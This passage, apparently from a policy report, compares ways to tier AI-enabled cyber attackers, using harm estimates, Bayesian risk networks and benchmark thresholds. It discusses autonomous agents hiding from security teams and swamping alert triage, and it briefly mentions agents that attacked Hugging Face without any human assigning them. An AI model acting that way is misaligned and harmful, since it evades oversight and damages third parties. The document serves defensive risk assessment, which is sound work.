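Anterola and colleagues use a shorter formula that calculates yearly harm from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the increase below $1 billion, restricted access would have to cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The strongest argument for a risk model is that it can give regulators a target like this for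 safeguards, which no tier can do.

The figures are illustrative, though. About 73% of the extra harm comes from the two lowest attacker tiers, but Anterola and colleagues call this a modelling choice rather than a finding. The low tiers' share follows from how they divided an estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among different kinds of attack.

The model also assumes that AI adds a fixed proportion to the existing number of attacks. If agents worked at full speed without people, the number of attacks might depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of criminals, and the estimate would be too low. But the model also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which makes the estimate too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

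Better data would help, but basic counts are often missing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. Financial companies have long been favourite targets, so the counts for other industries may be no better.

#### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

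A Bayesian network makes a risk estimate easier to update. It is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows how one thing affects the probability of another. SaferAI's risk models are Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous.

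They object to the fixed cut-offs in developers' safety policies, which treat a model as safe just below the line and risky just above it. They also criticise vague words such as "meaningful", and policies that mention attacks on hardened targets without stating whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that an agent can hide from a typical security team. The assessor gives the agent a 30% chance of completing an attack if it can hide and a 5% chance if it can't. The overall chance of completing an attack is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%.

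The agent then passes a test of hiding that 80% of agents with the ability pass, along with 20% of those without it. The probability that the agent can hide rises from 40% to 73%, and the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 15% to 23%. With a fixed cut-off, the same result would either have moved the agent from "safe" to "dangerous" or changed nothing.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is sparse, that experts disagree, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats that help them sell products. Somebody also has to keep revising the network's structure as attackers change their methods. Their worked example is phishing, which gives little guidance on an agent that spends days inside a computer network.

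The main weakness of all these models is that their totals can look precise even when the inputs are guesses. They also still use tiers: Murray and colleagues label their scenarios OC1 to OC5, and Anterola and colleagues use AT1 to AT5, because estimating someone's chance of success requires first describing that person.

### Three objections to new tiers

#### A defence needs to know only the hardest attack it must stop

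For many protective measures, a company can ignore scale and consider only an agent's depth of skill. A physical security key that stops an agent once will stop it a million times if nothing about the attempts changes.

The objection fails where a defence has limited capacity. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 alerts a day and picks them at random. If an intruder sets off five alerts, the team examines all five. If a fleet sets off 2,000, and only one comes from a copy that got in, the team has a 2.5% chance of examining that one. Neither attacker needs more skill than the other. Better software for sorting alerts would improve those odds, but the company would buy it because of the fleet's scale.

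Speed matters in a similar way, since a fast intruder may finish before anyone responds.

#### Anyone can rent agents, so they raise every human tier

This is a strong objection to giving directed or delegated agents a tier of their own, because their operator is already placed in one. The 832 accounts fit this view, since 80% of the users had used Claude Code, and Guru and colleagues saw more low-skilled people using AI inside live networks.

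But agents don't raise every tier equally. In SaferAI's models, amateur phishing gained the most from the AI of late 2025, and gains didn't rise or fall steadily with attacker strength. If an amateur and a professional rent the same agent and let it work unsupervised, they may end up with nearly the same technique. That would narrow the gap between the lowest tiers and make knowing who is behind an attack less informative.

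The objection also doesn't account for attacks that no one assigned. No one at OpenAI or elsewhere had sent the agents to Hugging Face, so there was no human attacker to move up a tier.

#### Thresholds date within months

Cybench's history supports this objection. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues used the Cybench puzzles partly because models still had room to improve on them; the model they cited solved about 60%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best models solved about 93%.

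Another proposed trigger for extra safeguards is any full completion of AISI's cyber range The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, a leading model, had already done this in April, before the trigger was proposed.

The trigger also shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how many times it is tested. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. Fixing the number of runs in advance, as they recommend, is therefore essential.

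Thresholds go out of date, which is a good reason to date each placement but not to abandon definitions. "Works for a day to a month without human help" will mean the same in 2028 as it does now, even if every leading model can do it by then. A definition based on a benchmark score or a named model is useful only while that benchmark or model is in use. "A hardened network" falls between the two because defences improve, so the tester should name the cyber range and its version.

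Even a good definition can stop being useful when every new agent reaches the top tier. The scheme's maintainers can then add a higher tier without changing the existing ones, so earlier placements keep their meaning.

### Match the option to the use

| Use | Best option | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a company's defences | Human tier with a stated equivalent | Likely number of attempts and speed |
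| Securing agents inside a company's own network | Separate category | The model, its permissions and its depth of skill |
| Deciding whom a model test should represent | Zhang's profile | A second profile for the agent if it works unsupervised |
| Comparing agents or campaigns over time | Scale-and-endurance measures | Blanks for unknown entries, and no combined rank |
| Deciding how widely to release a model | Profile of the likely operator, plus a dated test result | A risk model to compare forms of access |
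| Estimating harm across a country or an industry | Risk model | Ranges for every factor, and the source of each |

The human tiers are still the best choice for most assessors, who need the first row. The tier should describe depth of skill, because that determines which protective measures an agent can defeat. Measures of scale and endurance should be listed alongside the tier and can guide staffing and response times.

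Testers could find out whether a new ladder is worth having by running a dozen agents on the same set of defended networks. If the agents that work on the most targets also last longest, stay hidden longest and get into the best-defended networks, one rank could represent all four measures, as it roughly does for people. If the agents' order changes from one measure to the next, a single tier would hide the differences defenders most need to know.
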